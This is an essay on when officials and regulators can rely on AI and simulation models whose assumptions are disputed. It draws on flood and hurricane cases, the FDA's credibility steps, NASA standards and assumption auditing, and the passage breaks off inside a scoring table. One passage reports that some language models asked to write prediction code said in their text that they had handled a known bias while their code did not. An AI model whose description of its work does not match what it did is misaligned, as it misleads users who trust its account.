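# Relying on AI forecasts and simulations in safety decisions when their assumptions are disputed

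## What it means to rely selectively on a disputed model

Public agencies, hospitals, utilities and companies use computer models, and increasingly AI systems, to predict floods, storms, fires and human behaviour. They often have to act even though the model contains a *disputed assumption*, which is one that informed people reject or doubt and that the available data do not settle. *Selective reliance* means acting on a model's output in some cases and setting it aside in others. It can be good practice, but people can also use it to get the answer they already wanted.

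On 14 July 2021, officials in the Ahr valley in western Germany had to decide whom to evacuate. *Causes of the exceptionally high number of fatalities in the Ahr valley* (Rhein and Kreibich, 2025) describes the forecast and the hazard map they had. The forecast, from the day before, put the coming peak at 5.74 metres at the Altenahr gauge, two metres above the flood of 2016, which killed nobody. The map covered an "extreme" flood, but its makers used flow records that begin in 1947, so they left out a flood in 1804 that was similar in size to the one in 2021. At 23:09 the municipality of Altenahr asked people within 50 metres of the river to leave. The water rose to about 10.2 metres, and 134 people died in the valley. Three-quarters of the deaths that Rhein and Kreibich could place on the map happened outside the hazard map's danger zones. The case does not depend on AI, but an official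 with an AI forecast faces the same problem. The output puts a limit on the danger, critics can say that the limit comes from leaving out the worst case, and the official has to decide that day.

### How three kinds of system produce a prediction

Developers build some systems by fitting a function that links inputs to outcomes across many past cases, then applying it to a new one. The newer AI weather models work this way. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, they learn from decades of global weather data how pressure, wind and temperature vary together, and use those relationships to estimate what comes next. The training data can bring assumptions into the model. For hurricane intensity, Kieu (2026) notes in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* that direct observations are sparse over the open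 ocean, where storms do much of their developing, and that developers fill the gap with output from physics models that have errors of their own.

Developers also make assumptions when they choose the *target*, the quantity a model predicts. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted spending well for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

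Their main concern is a subtler version of this, which they call decision dependency. A child-welfare agency wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if it does nothing, but its records show outcomes after it intervened in some cases and not in others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that out of 100 similar children, the agency intervened for 80, of whom 8 came to harm, and left 20 alone, of whom 8 came to harm. A model trained on all the records estimates a risk of 16%. The risk for a child left alone is 40%, so the model underestimates the danger to children whom intervention protects. The agency needs $E[Y(0)\mid X]$, the expected outcome without intervention given the recorded features $X$, but the model estimates $E[Y\mid X]$, the expected recorded outcome. The usual repair is to train only on the children left alone. That works if the agency's past choices depended on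 nothing relevant beyond $X$, and if it left alone some children with each set of features. The first condition fails if a screener acted on something in a caller's voice and never recorded it, so the repair relies on an assumption that people can also dispute.

A second kind of system is a simulation, which uses rules to calculate how something changes over time. Traditional weather models start from current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere. Agent-based models, which many groups built for COVID-19, give each simulated person rules for moving, meeting and infecting. A simulation's assumptions are in its rules, its settings (how infectious, how many contacts a day) and the hypothetical scenario the modellers were asked to run. *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* (2025), a paper on school-closure models, warns that the uncertainty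 modellers report often leaves out the possibility that the model itself has the wrong form. The two kinds of system overlap, since many AI weather models learn their rules from records and then use them to step the atmosphere forward, and physics-based models supplied the baseline for their training, as a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center says in AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

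Language models are the third kind. A user can give the model a question and ask for a probability, or describe an invented person, ask what that person would do, and repeat this for hundreds of such people. The output depends on the training text and on the *configuration*, the full set of choices needed to run the model, including its version, prompt, persona, and settings. Among the work that Zhang and Coston review, Bertran and colleagues had AI analysts answer the same question from the same dataset and found that changing the model or persona changed the conclusions, even among analyses that passed a methods audit. Mallari and colleagues found that language models generally predicted reoffending less well than traditional models and human judges did.

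Language models now also write the other kinds of model, and can build assumptions into them without telling the user. Zhang and Coston asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic for code to predict outcomes without intervention. When the prompt gave no hint about decision dependency, none of the six older models dealt with it in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. The five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of healthcare answers. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the accompanying text acknowledged the problem but the code failed to fix it. Some of those answers included an honest statement that the code predicted risk under past practice, but this is of little help to a user who takes only the score. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate reached 99–100%.

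For all three kinds, somebody has to choose how to score the results, and the score decides which model people use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this point about WeatherBench, a public benchmark for weather models: those who select a model by its results there are also shaping early warnings and energy planning. A measure from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the National Hurricane Center's review of its 2025 season, shows how a score can carry a judgement. For storms that strengthen very fast they use the critical success index,

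$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}.$$

If ten such storms occur, a hypothetical model A that catches six with no false alarms scores 0.60, while a model B that catches nine with six false alarms scores 0.56. Model A scores higher even though it misses four dangerous storms and model B misses only one. The index counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but a coastal mayor may well consider a miss worse.

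### Four kinds of dispute

People who argue about a model are often arguing about different things. The DMDU Society, which studies decisions under deep uncertainty, says such uncertainty exists when the parties do not know or cannot agree on the system model, the probabilities of its inputs, or which consequences count and how much. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives nearly the same list. Within the item on probabilities, it helps to separate disputes over facts, which new measurements can settle, from disputes over whether the future will resemble the past, which no measurement of the past can settle.

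The reconstructions that Rhein and Kreibich cite put the flow of the 1804 Ahr flood at 1,090 cubic metres per second, probably close to that of the 2021 flood. They put its peak level at 7.29 metres, about three metres lower than in 2021, so anyone comparing only levels would call it a much smaller flood. After the 2021 disaster, James Daniell, quoted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2021), warned that buildings and flood defences had changed too much for a direct comparison of levels. He still wanted the risk maps to include both historical levels and historical flows.

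During the British foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001, one influential model assumed that the disease could spread between adjacent farms. *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?* (2025), a review of COVID-19 simulations, describes the case and the severe economic losses, environmental damage and loss of public trust that accompanied the response. The dispute was about the model's structure, specifically which routes of infection it should include, so better counts of infected animals would not have been enough to settle it.

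Some disputed assumptions concern whether the future will resemble the data. Using 1947 as the starting date assumes that about seventy years of river flow are a fair sample of the river's possible flows. AI weather models face the same objection. The Guardian's *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026) reports a study in which their forecasts of record-breaking events tended to fall too close to the historical range.

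*Values.* A formula that gives equal weight to misses and false alarms contains a value judgement, and so does one that uses money spent to measure medical need. *Mathematical models* (2024), an essay on the authority of models in policy, describes a broader case in which modellers show that a new technology is safe and attention shifts away from whether anyone wants it. Experts have no special standing in disputes over values, and more data will not settle them.

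A single number can involve several of these disputes at once. The Ahr flood map raised a question of fact (what happened in 1804), one of resemblance (whether a similar flood could happen again) and one of values (how rare a flood must be before a public map can leave it out).

### When selective reliance is justified

Selective reliance is justified when people choose which outputs to use by a rule that is based on measured skill and fixed beforehand, but not when they choose outputs to get the answer they want. The two practices can look identical to an outsider, since both involve using one output and ignoring another.

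The National Hurricane Center comes close to the justified kind. After each season Cangialosi and colleagues compare the forecasts with what the storms did. They measure skill against a simple baseline that knows only past storms and the present storm's recent behaviour:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b},$$

where $e_b$ is the baseline's error and $e_f$ the forecast's. In the Atlantic in 2025 the Center's own 48-hour track forecasts missed by 53.4 nautical miles on average, a skill of 72%, which implies a baseline error of roughly 190. The scores differ sharply by task. The European physics-based model did well on where a storm would be in four or five days and had little or no skill on how strong it would be. A forecaster who takes its track and ignores its intensity is relying selectively, for a reason that anyone could look up before the storm formed. One of the Center's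 tools, known as HCCA, builds this into a formula: it combines several models according to their past performance and corrects for their known biases.

The Center adopted Google DeepMind's AI model in a similar way. NOAA, the Center's parent agency, describes four stages: learning, first experiments, experimental use by forecasters and full operational use. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of the 2025 season nobody knew how much weight to give the new model. It finished the season with one of the best records of any model, and in 2026, according to AFP, the Center added it to some of its combined forecasts. Even then, the case for relying on it depended on which quantity was being forecast. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures to 6 September in which HCCA, not the AI model,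 led on intensity.

The example does not fit the definition perfectly. Dan Brown of the Center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that specialists use experience to decide which of them best capture a given storm. A strict reading of the definition would exclude judgement made on the day. In favour of that judgement, the Center scores its official forecasts by the same measure as the models, and in 2025 those forecasts beat most of the models.

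*Mathematical models* illustrates unjustified selective reliance with a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who served as a US Army weather officer in the Second World War. Statisticians in his unit tested the month-ahead forecasts and found them no better than chance. The forecasters asked to stop, but were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes". The essay also describes backers of models who present the output as a prediction when they want to persuade people, then say it was only ever a what-if exercise when critics attack it.

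### What blanket trust and blanket rejection cost

It would be simpler to trust the model always, or never. The Ahr flood shows the harm that always trusting it can do, and Honolulu came close to repeating that harm on 19 March 2026. Forecasters expected a few inches of rain at most, and wrote that the forecast carried "atypically high uncertainty for such a short lead time". Civil Beat's *Flying blind* (2026) found that by 8:25 that evening the water at a key stream gauge had risen two feet in two hours, and that city officials dismissed the rise. Residents later waded and swam from their homes. The head of the emergency centre blamed vague forecasts and a broken radar, with some reason, but the officials still seem to have trusted the forecast more than the forecasters did.

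Rejecting a disputed model can also do harm, though the harm is harder to see. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). A forecaster who refused on principle to use a model without physical equations would have begun by preparing the wrong coast. NOAA reports that the official forecast for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025, was off by only 11 nautical miles four days ahead, and that the AI model predicted the track better than any other individual model. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes the head of Jamaica's weather service saying that early evacuation saves lives. That is the developer's own page, and the official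 forecast drew on many models, so nobody can say how many lives the AI model saved. The National Weather Service interview also cautions against judging a tool by one storm, and mentions others on which the traditional models did better.

Refusing every model with a disputed assumption would leave very few models. *Assumptions, Modeling and Risks* (2026), a paper on statistics in drug development, observes that assumptions that are easy to challenge may still be useful in a specific context. An objection to an assumption is a reason to check how much the model's answer depends on that assumption for the decision at hand.

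### Who can see what

Such a decision usually involves or affects five parties, who see very different amounts of the model. The *developer* sees the most, including the code, data and discarded versions, but may know little about the subject. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry told KJZZ that most people who build AI weather models are software engineers, not meteorologists. The *commissioner*, such as a ministry that orders a flood map, chooses the question and often the scenario, but usually sees reports rather than code.

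A *reviewer* sees what the developer shares and what can be checked from outside. Hurricanes occur every year, so a reviewer can score a hurricane model against actual storms without examining how it works. Someone reviewing a map of a once-in-centuries flood has no regular results to check it against.

A decision-maker typically receives a model's results as a number, a map or a briefing. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on sixteen interviews with people working in or close to medicine, law, journalism and public services. Some clinicians struggle to judge what a good model is and do not know who would be liable for following a bad one. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which people relied on algorithms both too little and too much.

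*Those affected* may see only the decision, and sometimes not even that. Rhein and Kreibich cite a finding that 29% of the people hit by the 2021 flood in Rhineland-Palatinate had received no warning. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that experts should produce the evidence that a model is reliable, and that the public is entitled to an assurance that this evidence exists and meets proper standards. That assurance may be enough for a weather forecast, which anyone can check against the weather that follows. It seems less adequate for a defendant who has been given a risk score. A lawyer whom Yu and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the defence could cross-examine an expert who testified that a client was likely to reoffend, but cannot question a score.

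## Fixing the permitted use, the tests and the reviewers before the output is seen

A rule about when to rely on a model gives little protection if people write it after seeing the output. They can then look for a test that the model passes or one that it fails, depending on whether they like the answer.

Suppose that a model has no skill, and that any one test has a 5% chance of passing it by luck. If an analyst can choose among $k$ unrelated tests, the chance that at least one of them gives a pass is

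$$1-0.95^{k},$$

which is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. Critics have the same freedom. A good model that passes each test 90% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least one test in ten. Tests that use the same records tend to agree with each other, so the real figures would usually be lower, but the problem remains.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Of the two hypothetical hurricane models compared earlier, model A scores better on the critical success index, but model B misses fewer storms. Both measures are reasonable, so an analyst who chooses between them after seeing the results is in effect choosing the model.

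Committing in advance removes that freedom, but a developer can still commit to a test that almost any model would pass. So it also matters who sets the pass mark and who checks it.

### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has proposed a procedure in which companies make the plan before they see the result. The procedure appears in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence on whether a drug is safe, effective and of good quality. The FDA defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a particular *context of use*, so a model can be credible for one use and not for another. Context of use is the FDA's term for the *permitted use*, the written statement of which question an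 output may help to answer and how much weight it may carry. The ideas behind the procedure's first three steps come from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, so they don't depend on the model being AI.

**Step 1** is to state the question. In the FDA's invented example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after the dose. The data showed that some participants were at low risk, so the company now wants to know which participants it can send home without the 24-hour stay.

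Step 2 is to define the context of use: what the company will model, how it will use the output, and whether it will also use other evidence. Here the model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and that prediction alone determines who goes home.

**Step 3** is to assess *model risk*, which combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the model contributes relative to other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious a wrong decision would be, based on the severity and probability of harm. The consequence rating ignores the model's role, since sending the wrong person home is equally dangerous whether a model or a person makes the mistake. Drug A rates high on both, so its model risk is high. In the FDA's other example, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of Drug B. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so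 the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

In the Drug A example, the model needs a lower sensitivity if it has less influence on the decision. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 50 of 1,000 people who take the drug will have the reaction, and the company will accept at most one of those 50 being at home when it happens. If the model alone decides who goes home, it must catch 49 of the 50, a sensitivity of 98%. Now suppose a doctor also runs a separate blood test, and sends home only people whom both the model and the blood test rate as low risk. If the blood test catches 80% of the cases the model misses, the model can miss five, because the blood test will catch four of them. The model then needs a sensitivity of only 90%.

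The difference in the evidence needed is much larger. If a model catches all $n$ reaction cases in a test set, the company can claim with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least $s$ only if

$$s^{n}\le 0.05.$$

For a sensitivity of 98% this takes 149 reaction cases, and for 90% it takes 29. At 50 reactions per 1,000 people, the company needs test records from about 3,000 participants to use the model alone, but only about 580 to use it alongside the blood test. Both figures assume that the model misses no reaction cases in the test, so in practice the company would want more records. A company with 1,000 test records could therefore justify using the model alongside the blood test but not alone, however well the model scored, and it could work this out before running anything.

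All of this depends on the blood test catching people whom the model misses. If the test measures something the model already uses as an input, both may miss the same people, and the model's influence is higher than it looks. The 80% figure is an assumption that needs evidence too.

In **Step 4**, the company writes a plan describing the model, its training data, how it was trained and how it will be evaluated. The FDA wants stricter pass marks for high-risk models, and confidence intervals on every estimate of performance. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example from a different trial or health system, and the company has to justify any overlap. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. For the joint use of Drug A's model, it would test the doctor's decisions as well as the model's scores.

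For a decision, the *validation* that matters is comparing a model's outputs with what happened under conditions like those of the intended use. Some AI developers use "validation data" for the records that help them choose between versions of a model. The FDA calls these records tuning data instead. They have already shaped the model, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

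In **steps 5 and 6**, the company carries out the plan and then reports the results, including any deviations from the plan. Readers can compare the report with the plan to see whether the company changed its test.

**Step 7** is to judge whether the model is adequate for the context of use. The FDA lists five possible responses if it isn't. The company can (1) bring in other evidence so that the model has less influence, (2) test more rigorously or add development data, (3) add controls that reduce the risk, (4) change the modelling approach, or (5) reject or revise the context of use.

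These responses let a company choose the pass mark after seeing the result. Suppose Drug A's model needs 98% to be used alone but reaches only 92%. The company then adds the blood test, which lowers the requirement to 90%, and reports that the model passes. This may be sensible, but to set the pass mark before seeing the result, the company would have to test the revised use on new patients, and step 7 doesn't require that. The FDA also doesn't insist on seeing the plan before the test. It "strongly encourages" early discussion, and in some cases lets the company keep the final report on file until the agency asks for it. In those cases, whether the pass mark is set before the test depends on the company's own discipline.

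The FDA has not finalised the framework. Its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the document as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as "still pending finalization". Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than legal duties. The timing is hard to predict because the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact for questions, says the leadership of the FDA's agency-wide AI work is unclear.

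The approach has still spread within the FDA. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports that a March 2026 draft guidance on alternatives to animal tests also starts from the context of use, and that the FDA's database of past cases includes a warning that a method's inclusion in an earlier review does not mean general approval. An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 proposes a similar pair of ratings for medical devices that use generative AI, one for how far the device acts on its own and one for the harm if someone relies on a wrong output. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to anything.

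### NASA's grades, and two general guides

NASA began work on a standard for models and simulations in response to the 2003 Columbia accident, according to *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* by Babula, Bertch and colleagues. The current version, NASA-STD-7009B, replaced 7009A in March 2024 (NASA, *Standard for Models and Simulations*, 2024). Validas, a company that works with the standard, counts 43 mandatory requirements in *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*

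The FDA's ratings describe the decision and the model's part in it. NASA also grades the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 4. According to Validas, level 0 means insufficient evidence. For validation, level 4 means that all the model's outputs compare favourably with data from the real system across its full operation. Few models of rare disasters could reach that level, because the data don't exist. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, presented an early version of the scale that separated the rigour a use requires from the rigour the modellers have achieved. This separation helps a programme commit to a standard in advance. If it decides that a use needs level 3 for validation and the model reaches only level 2, everyone can see the shortfall, and nobody can decide afterwards that level 2 was enough without changing the written requirement.

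The grades are easy to misuse. ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* says that NASA requires separate assessments of the model's capability and of its results, and that the usual charts give ordinal ratings. These ratings show order but not distance, so their average means little. A model graded 4, 4, 4 and 0 has the same average as one graded 3 on everything, though it has insufficient evidence on one factor. Setting a minimum grade for each factor would catch this gap.

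At NASA, the programme that wants to use the model defines the acceptance criteria, and a delegated technical authority approves them. Under its own framework, the FDA can do something similar, but only if the company consults it in time. According to a NASA presentation (2010) on the original standard, analysts must give decision-makers explicit caveats, an estimate of the uncertainty with its basis, and the results of the grading.

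The British government's general guide, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), has a much wider scope, covering the quality of all government analysis. Its checks extend to machine learning models, spreadsheets and even "back-of-napkin-type calculations", according to the UK Government's *Quality assuring analysis*. A pre-publication draft of the revised edition uses "shall" for what analysts must always do and "should" for what they must either do or explain why they did not.

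In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011 with looser guidance. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". But KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that supervisors will still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, as Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank that wants to base a decision on a language model's forecast would therefore have to write its own rules.

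### What to write down in advance

None of these documents includes a short form that a small agency could fill in. The table below is a sketch of one, with invented entries based on the joint version of the Drug A example.

| What to fix | Example entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The model and the blood test together decide who goes home. The model never decides alone. | A busy ward using the score as its only ground |
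| Configurations | One named version with fixed settings. Any other version counts as a new model. | Trying versions until one passes |
| Pass mark | A sensitivity of at least 90% at the lower end of the confidence interval, in patients from a different trial | Calling 85% "close enough" |
| Validator and payer | A hospital group with no stake in the drug. The trial's oversight board chooses it, and the company pays a flat fee in advance. | A validator whose income depends on a pass |
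| Failure | Everyone stays for 24 hours. A second attempt needs new test patients. | Turning a failed test into a footnote |

The configuration needs the most care with language models. Five prompts, three personas and two model versions make 30 configurations, and a user who runs them all and reports one can choose the result they prefer, as can an analyst who runs 30 tests. The plan can name a single configuration, or list all 30 and commit the user to reporting the full spread of results. Researchers have proposed similar reporting duties for simulations of people. A test result also applies only to the model version that produced it. The FDA expects companies to monitor models that stay in use and to repeat parts of the plan, possibly including retraining and retesting, when a change affects performance. It also wants the maintenance plan to state what triggers retesting.

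Independent validators need access to the model and its training data. According to RAPS's *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI*, the trade group BIO told the FDA that drug companies often use AI models from outside vendors, which they neither own nor have complete access to. BIO asked for a way to let the agency see what it needs while protecting the vendors' secrets. Without access, a validator can still compare outputs with outcomes, but can't check whether the test patients were already in the training data. If they were, the comparison shows little about how the model performs on new patients. It is best to negotiate access before buying the model, when the buyer can still refuse the deal.

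It is harder to settle who pays. A validator who is chosen by the developer and hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Setting a flat fee, having someone other than the developer choose the validator and guaranteeing a right to publish the result all weaken that incentive. They don't remove it, because in a specialised field the few qualified people may expect to work for the developer one day.

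The failure entry should specify what people will do without the model. Otherwise, they may just argue about a failed test too. The entry is easy to write for Drug A, because the old practice was safe, though expensive. A flood agency may have no safe default, so its plan has to name the next best source of information, such as river gauges or an older model, and who will act on it.

### Emergencies

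Fixed rules can be too rigid in an emergency. The people who write them can't foresee every case, and following them exactly could mean ignoring the best information available. In 2025, for example, a rule requiring a full season of scores would have kept forecasters from using Google DeepMind's hurricane model. Similarly, a flood agency might approve a model only for river levels within its records, then receive a forecast far above them. It would be unreasonable to refuse to look at that forecast because it falls outside the model's permitted use.

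Rules fixed in advance should allow exceptions, as long as whoever makes one records it, gives reasons and sets a time limit. Suppose an agency allows an untested model to guide where it sends rescue crews, but not whom it evacuates. One night a flood destroys the main gauge, and the duty officer uses the model to order an evacuation. She logs the rule she is departing from, her reasons (the gauge is gone and the model forecasts a three-metre rise) and when the exception ends (six in the morning, unless a second officer renews it). Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it within a week.

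Official guidance already contains much of this. The FDA accepts alternative approaches that satisfy the law and asks for a record of deviations, and the British "comply or explain" rule follows the same logic. The time limit matters because, without it, an exception can become the new rule unnoticed.

An officer who departs from the rule with ten minutes to act may not have time to write down her reasons. If she writes them the next day, when she knows how the flood turned out, they have the same defect as a test chosen after the result. A short phone call recorded before the order would be better evidence than a careful memo written after it. If an agency makes exceptions in eight storms out of ten, it is following a different rule, and it should write that rule down and test it. If every exception favours the cheaper action, a reviewer should suspect that people are choosing the action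 first and finding reasons for it afterwards.

An agency can avoid some exceptions by writing the emergency rule in advance too. For example, it might allow an untested model to add districts to an evacuation but not to remove any. This works where leaving home is mostly an inconvenience, but it works badly for hospitals, because moving patients can kill them. For a hospital, the agency would need to weigh the harm of an unnecessary evacuation against the harm of a missed one before it fixed the rule.

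## Listing a model's assumptions and grading the evidence for them

A test fixed in advance can still mislead if nobody knows what the model assumes. In the Ahr valley, the hazard map was based on flow records that began in 1947, and an official who knew that could have asked about earlier floods. An *assumption register* lists each assumption a model makes, the evidence for it, who disputes it, and which direction the output would shift if it were wrong.

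In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The government asked the public-health institute, RIVM, how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal. RIVM calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with about 110 cases a year nationwide. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes how de Jong and colleagues later examined the calculation and found 35 assumptions, some of which RIVM's report didn't state. Experts, including some from RIVM, then ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the answer, and those ranked most influential had the weakest support. The most troublesome assumptions came with figures that RIVM had taken from other fields, such as the relative risks from epidemiology.

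### Building the register

Modellers can most easily list their assumptions while building the model. For models without such a list, Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen suggest reconstructing the calculation from documents, interviews and critical review (*A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, 2005). They tried this on two indicators in a Dutch environmental report and found 23 assumptions behind one and 24 behind the other.

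For a trained model, the documentation should give the years, places and inputs in the training data. Using the model assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones in each of these respects. The auditor then traces the data back to whoever measured it, and compares what the model was trained to predict with what the decision-maker needs to know. Any point where one model feeds another is also worth checking closely. PBL, the Dutch environment agency, notes in its guidance that one model's output often doesn't fit the next model's input, so analysts have to make further assumptions to connect them.

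A model's builders know about undocumented shortcuts, but they forget some of them. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) quotes Elijah Millgram's remark that even the people who made a model normally won't remember many of its assumptions. So the auditor should interview critics and people who know the place being modelled, as well as the builders.

Assumptions that nobody varied are the hardest to find. The safety model for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in the United States had 286 sub-models. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the modellers varied the rate at which water seeps through the rock between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found that a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests had reached the depth of the store, which suggested a rate of about three metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform,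 so trying every value in their range would not have shown them that a model with cracks and faults was more realistic.

Such gaps may be common. In *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025) examined 2,942 papers that used water models. Only 978 mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords, and about 30% of those contained a technical sensitivity analysis. Puy and colleagues conclude that about 90% of all the papers may have produced numbers without a stringent analysis. The true share could be lower, since they didn't search the full text of the other 1,964 papers. The analyses they did find varied a median of seven inputs, which is few given that two well-known water models have 30 and 44 parameters. An auditor can ask for a list of every input and setting, cross off those the builders varied, and ask about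 the rest.

The entries in the register below are invented for illustration. A trained model forecasts a river's level 24 hours ahead, and a town evacuates its riverside streets if the forecast is above 6 metres.

| Assumption | How the auditor found it | Evidence | Who disputes it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records since 1975 include floods as large as any the river can produce. | Documentation | 45 years of readings, but a flood mark from 1824 on the church wall is higher than all of them | A hydrologist and a local historian | Forecasts of the largest floods are too low. |
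| The day's average level is a good guide to its peak. | Tracing the target | Good for slow floods. In three fast ones the peak was up to 0.9 metres higher. | The fire service | Forecasts of fast floods are too low. |
| Rain forecasts are as accurate as the rain measurements in the training data. | Tracing the data | None. The builders tested the model only on measured rain. | The weather service | Errors grow in both directions, and the test score is too good. |
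| The dam upstream releases water as it did before 2020. | Interview | The operator changed the rules in 2022. | The dam operator | Forecasts may be too high or too low. |
| Debris never blocks the old bridge. | Looking for what nobody varied | None. The training data contain no blockage. | Residents who remember one in 1968 | Forecasts are too low above the bridge and perhaps too high below it. |
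| A forecast one metre too low is no worse than one a metre too high. | Training settings | None is possible, because this is a value judgement. | Riverside residents | The town misses more floods than residents would accept. |

The last column is useful because several of the errors go in the same direction. If the flood is both very large and very fast, the forecast may be too low for two reasons, and nothing else in the register would reliably raise it.

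### Seven rules for a wider audit

A register describes what is in the model. *Sensitivity auditing* also covers who framed the question, whose interests the model serves and what was left out. Saltelli and colleagues proposed seven rules for it, and Lo Piano and colleagues restate the rules and apply them to four fields. Most of the breaches below come from their cases.

1. *Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics.* The auditor compares the size of the model with the evidence behind it. Some models of how people and rivers affect each other gain more and more social parameters, although researchers know too little about the social processes to set them.
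2. *Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude.* This means building the register. RIVM's failure to state all its assumptions in the power-line report is a breach.
3. *Detect garbage in, garbage out.* Here the phrase covers uncertainty that modellers have shrunk to make a result look firm, or inflated to make it look worthless. One study of future food supply projected that the world would need 438 million fewer hectares of farmland by 2050. That is a figure to three digits, when estimates of today's farmland are uncertain by around 20%.
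4. *Find sensitive assumptions before they find you.* Modellers should look for the assumptions that could overturn their result before they publish it. The economist Nicholas Stern ran a sensitivity analysis of his estimate of the cost of climate change only after critics had contested the estimate.
5. *Aim for transparency.* Can an outsider get the code and the data, and make sense of them? A European project tested policies against childhood obesity with a proprietary model that the public could not examine.
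6. *Do the right sums, not just the sums right.* The auditor asks who might lose from the decision and whether the model includes what matters to them. Flood modellers may ask which future is most likely when residents want to know what each policy would do for the future they prefer.
7. *Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.* The auditor checks that the modellers varied the uncertain inputs together. Many health economists vary one at a time, and so miss cases where two moderate errors combine into a large one.

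The European Commission uses models to compare policy options before it proposes laws. For uncertainties that analysts can quantify, its *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) recommends *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much of the variation in an output comes from each uncertain input. The toolbox advises extending this to sensitivity auditing when the framing needs a deeper assessment or when stakeholders have a major disagreement about the nature of the problem. In its example of a sensitivity analysis, the estimated damage from a possible accident at a chemical plant runs from €2 billion to €20 billion, and the stock of flammable material contributes most to that spread. Knowing this helps if the argument is about how to make the plant safer, but a better estimate of the stock won't settle the argument if neighbours object to having a chemical plant there at all. An audit of the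 framing might at least clarify what the argument is about.

The evidence for sensitivity auditing consists mostly of critiques of other people's work. Lo Piano and colleagues show that the rules can expose weaknesses in that work, but their four cases don't test whether an audit leads to better decisions. The rules leave a lot to judgement, so two auditors could disagree on whether a model is too large for its evidence.

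### Scoring an assumption

The evidence column of a register may contain forty years of measurements in one row and a guess in the next. NUSAP, a notation that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz published in 1990, makes such differences easier to see. The name stands for the five parts of a reported quantity. For a river-level forecast, the *numeral* might be 6.4, the *unit* metres, and the *spread* plus or minus 0.5. The *assessment* is an expert's judgement of the number's reliability, such as "optimistic". The *pedigree* is a set of scores for how the number was produced, such as how directly someone measured it and whether anyone checked it against independent measurements.

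Kloprogge and colleagues adapted pedigree scoring to assumptions. Reviewers score each assumption from 0 to 2 on six criteria, and a low score means the analysts' own judgement could have influenced the choice more. Here are invented scores for the assumption that the records since 1975 include floods as large as the river can produce.

| Criterion | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Practical limits on the analysts | With more time, they might have added older floods. | 1 |
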